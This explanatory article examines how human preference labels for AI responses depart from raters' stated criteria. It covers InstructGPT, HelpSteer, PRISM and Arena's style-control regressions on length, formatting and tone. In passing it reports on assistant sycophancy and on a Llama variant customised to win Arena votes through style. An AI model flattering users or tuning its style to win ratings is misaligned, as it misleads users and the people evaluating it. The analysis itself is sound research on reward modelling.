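# What raters of AI responses say they value and what their preference labels reward

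## How preference labels are collected, and what it means for them to depart from stated criteria

A preference label records a rater's judgment that one language model response is better than another, or an overall score that can be used to rank responses. Raters may be paid workers, subject experts, or users who vote on the answers they get. AI companies use the labels to train assistants and compare models. When researchers ask raters what they look for, most name correctness and helpfulness. Studies of the labels find that length, formatting, tone and confident wording also affect which response raters choose, in some cases more than factual errors do. Whether these findings conflict depends on how the labels were collected and exactly what is being compared.

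### From a prompt to a label

In the simplest version of the task, a rater reads a prompt and chooses between two responses, but practice varies a good deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3. For each prompt, one of about 40 contractors saw between four and nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for defects such as invented facts, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

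*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), had raters compare two responses and choose among six options, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. Raters could declare both responses invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look hard at small differences. Each rater also wrote a short rationale for their choice. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely, and the 22% where the average was zero. Each label used in training therefore combines several people's judgments, and checking it against one person's criteria requires the individual judgments.

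Preference labels can also come from scores. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each slider position as a number from 1 to 100, and these numbers determine the ranking.

### From labels to a reward model

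In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this method to an agent's behaviour, with people choosing the better of two short clips. Ouyang and colleagues used it to train language models to follow many kinds of written instructions.

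The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the chance that A wins is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. In the example, this quantity is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unlikely label changes the scores more than a likely one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding five to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

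The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. Suppose the winning responses in a dataset tend to be longer, tidier and more accurate than the losing ones. A reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any of those properties, and the labels alone do not identify the one that raters had in mind. What the model learns also depends on which responses are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

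*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other simplifying assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, pairs are independent, and who did the rating has no effect. These assumptions often fail in practice, and some researchers adjust the formula. The 2017 work on clips assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so even an overwhelming favourite has only a 95% predicted chance of being chosen. Others add terms for length and formatting to estimate how much style affects the vote.

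Preference labels are crude, but training on them has a large effect on what assistants do. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Whatever influences the labels can therefore also influence the finished assistant.

### Guidelines, priorities and reasons

"What raters say they value" can refer to the instructions they received, the importance they assign to qualities in general, or the reason they give for a particular choice, and writers often don't distinguish between them.

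Whoever designs the study sets the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers chose to reverse the order, so the change is not evidence of what the raters valued. Wang and colleagues ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and told raters to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how well coding answers suit particular kinds of user, the six raters were explicitly told that correctness was not the criterion, so picking the less correct answer did not violate their instructions.

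General priorities come from the raters themselves. Before any conversation began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good response, so participants were not simply repeating an instruction.

Raters give reasons for a choice after making it, and those reasons concern only one set of responses. PRISM participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", while the Nvidia raters wrote free text. Kirk and colleagues found that the PRISM participants' reasons correlated only weakly with their stated priorities. Except for safety, the reasons correlated strongly with how well participants thought the response had performed on the same quality. Kirk and colleagues suggested that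 the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the weak link between reasons and priorities. Whatever the cause, rationales are a poor substitute for a survey of priorities, and vice versa. Where raters worked under guidelines, a rationale that mentions correctness may reflect the instructions as much as the rater's own views.

### The gap as a difference between two sets of weights

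Psychologists who study judgment use a method called policy capturing for this problem. They show a person many cases that differ in several properties, record the person's judgments, and estimate how much each property contributed, which gives the captured weights. The person also reports how much each property matters, and the researchers measure self-insight by comparing these reports with the captured weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied this method to AI responses in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

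For a single rater one can write the difference in appeal between two responses as a sum:

appeal(A) − appeal(B) = b₁·(difference in accuracy) + b₂·(difference in length) + …

The b's are captured weights. If the rater also reports weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the gap is the difference between the pattern of the w's and the pattern of the b's. The weights cannot be compared number by number because their units do not match. A reported weight may be a position on a slider from 0 to 100, while a captured weight may be rating points per unit of length. One can instead compare the order of importance within a rater, for example by checking whether the quality reported as most important also has the largest captured weight. Or one can check across raters whether those who report caring more about accuracy also reward it more, as Chen and colleagues did. The two comparisons can give different answers.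 Everyone in a group might penalise errors less than they claim to, while those who claim to penalise errors most still penalise them more than the others do.

Several other things can look like a gap in this sense.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When two raters disagree, each may still be following their own stated criteria exactly, one wanting brevity and the other depth, so disagreement alone doesn't show that labels depart from those criteria.

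Labels can also depart from stated criteria through random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where they had first called one response only slightly better. If a rater has a stable favourite and picks it 80% of the time on each occasion, independently, the two choices will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the result is consistent with a fairly ordinary amount of random error. The sample is small, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. Random error makes the estimate of every captured weight less precise, but it does not by itself favour long answers.

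Some raters may also say openly that they want longer answers. Chen and colleagues searched the PRISM participants' written comments for requests about length. They detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and at least one for shorter answers from 7%. Both figures are probably too low, since a check by an independent coder suggested that the search caught only about a fifth of such requests. Raters who ask for more detail and then reward length are following their stated criteria on that point, and many of the raters behind pooled labels that favour length may be doing this.

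An apparent gap between stated criteria and labels can also come from poor measurement. To test whether people who value "factual and informative" responses reward them, a researcher needs a measure of that quality. One measure Chen and colleagues used was the number of numerals and capitalised words per hundred words, which is easy to compute but doesn't check whether the facts are right. If people's stated priorities fail to predict the weight their labels give this count, the count may be a poor measure of what they value. Chen and colleagues list this as an alternative to the explanation that people lack insight. They also list the possibility that preferences shift with the request, so that no single set of weights describes a person.

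### A wrong date

In an invented example, a rater taking a survey ranks accuracy first, well ahead of detail. She then asks when the Berlin Wall fell and why it mattered. One response gives the right date, 9 November 1989, and two sentences of explanation. She picks the other, which spends five paragraphs on the causes and the aftermath but puts the event in 1990.

A rater who prefers a more detailed response that contains an error may not have noticed the error, may have thought it trivial, or may have considered it a real fault but valued the extra detail more. The label is the same in all three cases, so it has the same effect on a reward model.

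More data from the same rater would distinguish between the explanations. The researcher can ask her to mark any factual errors after she has scored the responses, because asking earlier would prompt her to look for them. The researcher can also ask her to score a copy of the long answer with only the date corrected. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Marks the wrong date? | Long answer, right date | Long answer, wrong date | Short answer, right date |
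|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the error | No | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Noticed and forgave it | Yes | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Valued the detail more | Yes | 90 | 70 | 60 |

If the rater missed the error, the researcher can point it out and ask for a new score. A new score below 60 would suggest that she cares about accuracy but lacked the information to act on it. Her captured weight would then be near zero for errors a fact-checker would count and large for errors she knows about. Only the first weight affects what a reward model learns, but the second is the fairer test of whether she meant what she said in the survey.

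Some evidence suggests that raters often miss errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks and found that the crowdworkers missed factual errors, particularly in assertive text.

The third explanation raises the question of what "first" means. A rater who ranks accuracy first may mean that it carries the most weight, in which case enough detail can outweigh one wrong date without any inconsistency. She would contradict herself only if she meant that the more accurate answer should always win. Definitions of accuracy can also overlap with detail. The PRISM survey joined "factual" and "informative" in one item, and the Nvidia guidelines counted an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one. Under either definition, a long answer with one slip could pass for the more accurate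 of the two. Showing a gap between a rater's stated criteria and her labels therefore takes a series of choices in which accuracy and detail vary separately.

### Which claims need both kinds of data

Labels alone can show that longer responses win more often, provided the analysis accounts for confounders, which are properties such as completeness that vary with length and may be the real cause. Labels alone are also enough to predict that a reward model fitted to them may favour length. Comparing labels with guidelines can show that raters did not comply with their instructions. Surveys alone show what people say they value.

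The following claims are different, because each needs a report and a measurement from the same rater:

- that raters fail to follow their own criteria;
- that they lack insight into what drives their choices;
- that people who say they care more about accuracy penalise errors more;
- that an assistant could use a person's stated priorities to predict which response that person will choose.

Much of the best-known evidence does not meet this condition. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score responses by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group mark the errors. Factual errors lowered the scores less than refusals did. This identifies an important influence on the scores, but the study did not pair any scorer's stated criteria with that scorer's own judgments. Comparing survey results from one group with labels from another can at most suggest a mismatch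 in the population both groups come from. The Nvidia data include rationales and choices from the same people, but no separate report of their general priorities. PRISM has priorities, scores and reasons from the same participants, so Chen and colleagues could use it to compare reported and captured weights directly.

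## What raters say: importance ratings and written reasons

Correctness, helpfulness and clear writing come out near the top whether researchers ask raters to score a list of qualities or to explain a choice in their own words. These answers cover only what raters say they value, and they change a good deal with the form of the question.

### Importance ratings in PRISM

Before their first conversation, PRISM participants took a survey from Kirk and colleagues that had eight statements about what matters in an AI model. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The software hid the score so that participants would not anchor on earlier answers.

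After every conversation, participants considered seven of the eight qualities again. They looked back at their first message and the response they had scored highest. They rated how well that response had performed on each quality, and then how important each quality had been in choosing it over the others. The importance slider ran from "Very unimportant" to "Very important", and participants could mark a quality as not applicable.

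Chen and colleagues calculated the averages below for the 1,396 participants who went on to hold at least one conversation.

| Quality | Importance in the survey (0–100) | Importance as a reason for the choice (1–100) | Performance of the chosen response (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well-written and coherent (fluency) | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
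| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Helpfulness, factuality and fluency received the highest importance ratings in the survey. Only 2.8 points separate them, while individual answers have standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, so little can be concluded from their order. Participants disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values (standard deviation 26).

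The sliders let participants agree strongly with every statement, and 33 people gave all seven recurring qualities the same score. A high score for factuality therefore doesn't measure how much fluency or detail a person would give up to get it.

The list of statements also limits what the survey can find. No statement mentioned length, headings or tone, and the closest was about well-written and coherent responses. Participants could add something of their own in a free-text box, and 332 of the 1,500 did. The survey is good evidence that people think factual answers are important, but almost no evidence of how important they think length is.

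### Reasons for actual choices

Helpfulness is 7.0 points lower in the reasons column than in the survey, factuality 9.3 lower and fluency 4.2 lower. The survey measures agreement with a general statement about AI models, while the reasons questions measure importance in a single choice, so there is no reason to think that 85 means the same thing on both scales. The drops therefore don't show that people care less about these qualities once they have real responses in front of them. Participants also answered the survey only once but the reasons questions after each conversation, and they could skip a quality only in the reasons questions.

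The option to skip probably explains part of the only large rise, from 54.2 to 67.0 for values. In conversations where participants could talk about anything, they marked values as not applicable 21% of the time. People who saw no connection between their values and the choice were therefore left out of the average instead of lowering it with a low score. Kirk and colleagues had also asked for conversations about personal values and controversial topics, and these made up 61% of the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed.

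The order within each column is safer to compare than the scores. Factuality comes second in the survey, just ahead of fluency. In the written reasons it comes third, 3.2 points behind fluency and helpfulness, which tie for first. Participants marked each of these three qualities as not applicable in at most 3% of cases, so skipped ratings cannot explain much of the difference.

One explanation is that participants can see fluency on the page, while checking factual accuracy takes effort. Another is that the four responses rarely differed in factual accuracy, so it rarely affected the choice, even for participants who cared a great deal about it. The same seems true of safety. Chosen responses scored higher on safety than on any other quality, but participants rated safety as only a moderately important reason for choosing them. Many of the conversations were also about religion, politics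 or relationships, where participants may have had few facts to compare.

PRISM cannot separate these explanations because participants rated only the chosen response's performance. Showing whether factuality distinguished it from the other responses would require ratings of those responses too. Participants also gave their reasons after the whole conversation, which averaged 3.4 turns, so they were explaining a choice made some minutes earlier.

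Both orders come from self-reports, and the change between them suggests that factuality is less prominent when people explain a choice than when they state a principle. It does not show that people ignored factual errors when rating, because no one checked the responses for errors.

### What participants write without a list

PRISM also has two sets of free-text answers, which did not limit participants to a fixed list. In the survey, participants wrote a few sentences of instructions for an imagined AI model. After each conversation, they described what had been good, bad or missing.

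Kirk and colleagues counted the adjectives in both. In the 1,500 sets of instructions, the most frequent were "factual" (221 uses) and "accurate" (113). "Friendly" (99) and "polite" (79) appeared more often than "helpful" (75). The question asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features", which may have encouraged people to think about manners.

The order is different in the 8,011 pieces of feedback, where "helpful" leads with 437 uses and "factual" has 310. Per 1,000 words, "factual" drops from about 3.2 uses in the instructions to 1.3 in the feedback, while "helpful" rises from 1.1 to 1.9. The slider averages shift in the same way. The counts are rough because they leave out synonyms and include mentions of qualities the writer did not want. For example, one of the 89 uses of "creative" came from a participant who did not want creativity unless they asked for it.

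In their written feedback, a good number of participants also said that length and layout matter to them, surface features which were missing from the survey. Besides requests about length, Chen and colleagues detected praise for detail from 32% of participants, praise for brevity from 12%, and comments on formatting from 12%.

Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. This limit probably affected whether raters wanted longer or shorter answers, since people who get 50-word answers have more reason to ask for detail than people who get five paragraphs. Requests for longer answers outnumber requests for shorter ones in PRISM, but that may not hold for assistants that write at length.

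### Written reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference

The paid raters in HelpSteer2-Preference worked under guidelines, unlike PRISM participants. Wang and colleagues gave them little instruction on writing rationales, apart from how to refer to the two responses, and raters wrote about four sentences on average.

The researchers analysed 6,618 of these rationales, one per pair, in two ways. First, they took the 500 most common words, picked out those related to helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity, and counted the rationales containing them. They expected this to miss many mentions of these qualities, because a rater can praise accuracy without using any of the chosen words.

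They then asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, yes-or-no questions about whether each rationale discussed a given quality. The model answered yes for helpfulness in 77.5% of rationales, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%.

A further set of questions covered 24 factors from work by Sharma and colleagues (2023) on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues sorted these factors into three groups:

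- Factors close to the qualities in their own rating scheme, such as relevance, truthfulness and good structure, came up in 90.1% of rationales.
- Stylistic factors, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, came up in 5.9%.
- Sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with beliefs stated in the prompt, came up in 1.4%.

All ten factors in the "stylistic" group describe tone or persuasive effect. Writing quality, structure and conciseness are in the first group, and the model found them in 38.0%, 13.5% and 19.7% of rationales, respectively. The 5.9% therefore doesn't show that raters seldom mention style in the wider sense. They seldom mention tone, but they mention length and structure fairly often.

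Truthfulness is also a smaller part of the first group than the group's size suggests. The most common factor was being informative, at 63.7%, while truthfulness came up in only 16.0%.

The low figure for sycophancy, 1.4%, is weak evidence of how raters would treat responses that agreed with them personally. The sycophancy questions concerned agreement with the person who wrote the prompt, and the prompts came from other people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a response that flattered that person did not flatter the rater.

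### Did the guidance work, or do raters leave tone out?

Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy substantially influence human judgments. Wang and colleagues took their low percentages as a sign that their guidance had gotten raters to focus on substance.

The percentages would be the same if tone affected raters' choices but they didn't write about it, and they had several reasons not to. The guidelines' list of priorities did not include friendliness. Raters had also scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing them, so they had those words in mind when they wrote their reasons. A paid rater may also hesitate to tell an employer that they chose a response because it was nicer.

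This can happen without raters hiding anything. A rater who overlooked an error in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, would sincerely write that the response was more accurate, and the rationale would count towards correctness. The language model found mentions of authoritative or assertive wording in just 0.3% of rationales, which would be expected whether assertiveness had no effect or influenced raters without their noticing. Psychologists have even found that people will give reasons for choices they did not make.

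A controlled experiment could show which of the two readings is correct. Researchers would take pairs of responses, A and B, and write a friendlier version of A that makes the same claims at the same length. They would then show raters B and a randomly chosen version of A, and ask them to pick one and explain why. All raters would follow the same guidelines.

If A wins 50% of the time in its plain version and 60% in its friendly version, friendliness decided at least 10 of every 100 choices. If only 2 rationales in 100 mention friendliness, at least 8 raters in 100 left out something that decided their choice. If A wins equally often in both versions, Wang and colleagues are right about friendliness, at least for responses like these. If the friendly version wins more often and raters say that friendliness mattered, the guidance failed but the raters gave their reasons honestly.

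An easier check, using the existing data, would be to test whether the friendlier response still tends to win when the rationale never mentions tone. The answer would be less certain, because friendlier responses may also be better in other ways.

### Shorter justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia's next dataset shows how much these percentages depend on the room raters have to explain their choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on about 40,000 pairs of responses from more than 6,400 raters and asked them to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Raters of science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience.

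The researchers repeated the keyword count with the same word lists. The table gives the percentage of rationales that contain at least one word from each list.

| Rationales | Average length (characters) | Correctness | Coherence | Length and detail | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 483 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 39.2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 215 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 |
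| – General | 228 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| – Science and engineering | 223 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 33.5 | 17.7 |
| – Code | 247 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 19.6 |
| – Other languages | 144 | 41.9 | 39.1 | 21.7 | 10.5 |

Rationales in the older dataset are more than twice as long, and every percentage is higher. Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the newer dataset's limit of one or two sentences. The prompts, raters and guidelines also changed, so length may not be the only cause, but the table doesn't show that raters came to care less about correctness. The limit also seems to affect some qualities more than others. Words for helpfulness fell by more than half, and words for correctness by about a quarter. A rater limited to two sentences probably describes a specific fault and leaves out general praise.

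Experts working on science and engineering questions used a correctness word in 62.4% of rationales, compared with 49.4% for general raters on general prompts. The two sets of rationales are almost equal in length, which makes them easier to compare. Wang and colleagues suggest that facts matter more in science and engineering than in prompts such as a request for a story. Because both the questions and the raters differ, the figures cannot show whether expertise itself makes people think more about correctness.

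Words about length and detail are more common in the rationales for code. The researchers think this is because raters had instructions in their guidelines to check that code had enough comments.

Under the guidelines for the dataset as a whole, verbosity should in most cases have no direct effect on the ranking, except to break a tie. Yet 31.2% of rationales contain a word about length or detail. The word list includes "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which a rater could use to say that a response was complete, and the guidelines did call for completeness. Some raters may also have rewarded length against their instructions, but at most they would have departed from the guidelines, not from their own criteria.

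The figures in the two Nvidia papers conflict, and the reason is unknown. The 2024 paper found correctness words in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales, and the 2025 paper found them in 67.7%, apparently using the same words. The percentages for the other qualities also rose, by factors ranging from about 4 to 28, so a simple change of scale cannot explain the difference. The higher figure for correctness is closer to the 61.4% that the language model gave. Until someone repeats the count, comparing percentages within the 2025 table is safer than comparing them between the two papers.

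### Limits of the method

Wang and colleagues gave their HelpSteer2-Preference raters example rationales. One of these, which compares two answers about photosynthesis, is a good test of the categories. According to the rationale, both answers are correct, "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", and the better response has some extra facts.

The keyword count would find no matches in this rationale, because the lists contain "correct" and "format" but not "correctly" or "formatting". A language model asked whether the rationale discusses correctness could reasonably answer yes, although correctness was what the two answers had in common. None of the ten stylistic factors covers formatting, so if the main reason counted anywhere, it would probably be under "well-structured", in the 90.1%. The yes-or-no questions record which subjects a rater brought up, including any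 brought up because the responses were equal on them.

Such cases may be common. Raters were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions. "Slightly better" was the final result for about a third of all pairs, or 43% of those with a winner. If raters followed this rule, formatting, clarity or personal taste decided those pairs, even where the rationale also discusses correctness.

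The selection of rationales also limits the analysis. For each pair, the researchers picked one rationale at random from the raters whose own judgment matched the final result. This excludes raters who disagreed with the majority. It also excludes every pair that averaged out to a tie, because individual raters couldn't choose a tie. In those tied pairs, a small difference in tone would have been most likely to decide a rater's choice.

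Social approval is harder to correct for. In a survey, saying that facts matter takes no effort and makes a good impression. In paid work, the rationale is also a way for raters to show that they have done the job properly. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines told raters to avoid phrases such as "I think that", which makes it awkward for them to write that they simply liked an answer. Anonymous surveys and looser instructions might bring out more of such personal reasons, but they would not reveal influences that raters haven't noticed.

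To measure the language model's errors, human coders could read a sample of the rationales and mark, in each one, which difference the rater gave as decisive and which qualities the rater called equal. Comparing their marks with the model's answers would show how much of the 90.1% consists of reasons for the choice.

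## What predicts votes: regressions on length, formatting and tone

Raters cannot report influences they haven't noticed, so researchers also look for those influences in the labels themselves. They measure properties of each response, such as its length, and use regression to estimate how well differences in these properties predict which response wins. Much of this work uses votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and choose between them.

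### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with a strength for each language model (β_a for model a) instead of a score for each response. Each vote is represented by a row X, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, so Xβ is the left model's strength minus the right model's.

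These strengths mix together everything that wins votes, including presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for this under the name of style control. The correction adds the differences in style between the two responses, Z, with coefficients γ of their own:

P(left response wins) = σ(Xβ + Zγ)

The regression estimates β and γ together, choosing the values that make the actual votes most likely.

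The coefficient γ depends mainly on whether a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual. Suppose models a and b meet in two votes, with a on the left both times and length differences z₁ and z₂. The log-odds of a win for a (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing) are β_a − β_b + γz₁ and β_a − β_b + γz₂. Subtracting one from the other cancels the strengths and leaves γ(z₁ − z₂). If one model's answers were always twice as long as its opponent's, votes between those two alone could not separate the effect of length from that of strength.

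LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and defined the length difference as

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B).

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a 600-token answer against a 400-token answer gives 200/1,000 = 0.2. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more when the answers are short. It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled each style difference so that the coefficients could be compared.

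Suppose, for example, that one standard deviation of this measure is 0.2 and the length coefficient is 0.25 per standard deviation (both numbers are invented). If the two models are equally strong, the 600-token answer wins with probability σ(0.25) ≈ 56%. If its model would win 60% of the time at equal length, the log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.66 and its chance of winning rises to 66%. A 700-token answer against a 300-token one is two standard deviations longer, so it would win 62% of the time if the models were equally strong.

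### Length and formatting in Arena's votes

LMSYS fitted the model with length and Markdown lists, headers and bold text. The table gives the coefficients from three versions of that regression and from a 2025 version that also included emoji and tone.

| Style difference | 2024, all four | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 0.238 |
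| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 0.014 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four, and LMSYS called the effects of formatting second-order. On the scale of the worked example, the length coefficient raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%, while the list coefficient raises it to less than 51%.

Leaving length out of the regression makes the coefficient for lists more than three times as large, because answers with more lists tend to be longer and the number of lists partly stands in for length. An analysis of formatting that ignores length will therefore probably exaggerate how much formatting matters. Leaving formatting out barely changes the coefficient for length.

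The correction also changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. On prompts Arena classed as hard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the size of the changes shows how much a ranking can depend on style.

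A model's rank depends on both the size of the coefficient and how far the model's usual style differs from its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone.

### Emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the regression. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone of the responses into five categories, from "very negative" (such as angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic), and told it to ignore the user's messages.

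| Property | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Cheerful responses did better than neutral ones, while emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. The left-hand column shows how much of the tone effect remains when the regression also includes length and formatting. The coefficients for positive and neutral tone are more than 40% closer to zero there than in the right-hand column. This makes the left-hand column better evidence that a positive tone helps even without formatting, though the post cites the right-hand one.

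The post also reports that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates with no controls, so they also reflect differences in length, formatting and model strength. If the developers of the best models also trained them to be cheerful, cheerful responses would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult and the harsher response provides one. Even a strong effect of tone therefore need not conflict with a preference for helpful answers.

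Adding tone and emoji to the regression lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version of Llama to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Llama's fall suggests that the customisation worked partly through style, although the regression cannot show what Meta's developers intended.

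### How Arena applies the method now

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's staff noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. They switched the search leaderboard to the standard Bradley–Terry model while they studied the difference, which implies that style control was the default on at least some of the other leaderboards.

Arena has since used the same technique for influences other than style. In May 2026 it began to count votes from chats that started with a single model and that the site turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users favoured the response on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a variable for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

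The bias towards the answer on the left is easier to interpret than the effect of length, because a voter might well want a longer answer, but hardly anyone would defend choosing one for its position on the screen. Arena did not ask voters about this, however.

Outsiders can check some of this work because the ranking code is open source and the site releases a fraction of its data, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models based on its users' votes. Whatever drives the votes may therefore now affect a second kind of ranking.

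### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that collects votes differently. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally offers them a comparison between that model's next response and one from another model. They can decline before seeing either response. Otherwise they choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad", without knowing which model wrote which.

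Scale supplies human raters to AI developers. According to *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI recruited raters through Scale and the freelance platform Upwork. Scale therefore has a commercial interest in showing that its users' votes are informative. That is a reason for some caution about its claims for the ranking, but less about the findings on length, which make the raw votes look less reliable.

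The left response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two figures don't add to 100% because users could call a tie. If the side of the screen made no difference, the longer response won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so these are extreme cases. Some of the shorter responses may have been refusals, or short replies to requests that needed long ones. The percentages also come from raw votes, not adjusted for which models wrote the responses.

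Scale then fitted a regression on differences in length, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Users preferred responses that were longer, had more formatting and took longer to load. Scale reports the direction of these effects and the changes in ranking, but not the coefficients, so its results cannot be used to confirm Arena's finding that length matters much more than formatting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers on average, and controlling for length moved Pro from 1st to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Its responses often appeared as plain text because Scale used the raw API output, so the votes partly reflected how the test was set up.

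The result for loading time is odd, since people don't usually like waiting. Both responses appeared as the models produced them, so users could see which one was slower. Scale suggests that users may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. It also acknowledges that a property missing from the regression could explain the result.

### When length carries quality

A property missing from the regression could also explain the effect of length. A longer answer may cover more of the question, give an example or show the steps of a calculation. LMSYS raises this problem and gives the example of step-by-step explanations, which could both improve an answer and lengthen it. Holding the model fixed does not solve the problem, because the same model can give a thorough answer to one prompt and a thin answer to another.

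Suppose that voters want complete answers and slightly dislike length. One standard deviation more completeness adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length takes away 0.1. Suppose also that an answer one standard deviation longer is, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more complete. A regression that includes length but not completeness will give length a coefficient of about

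0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.26.

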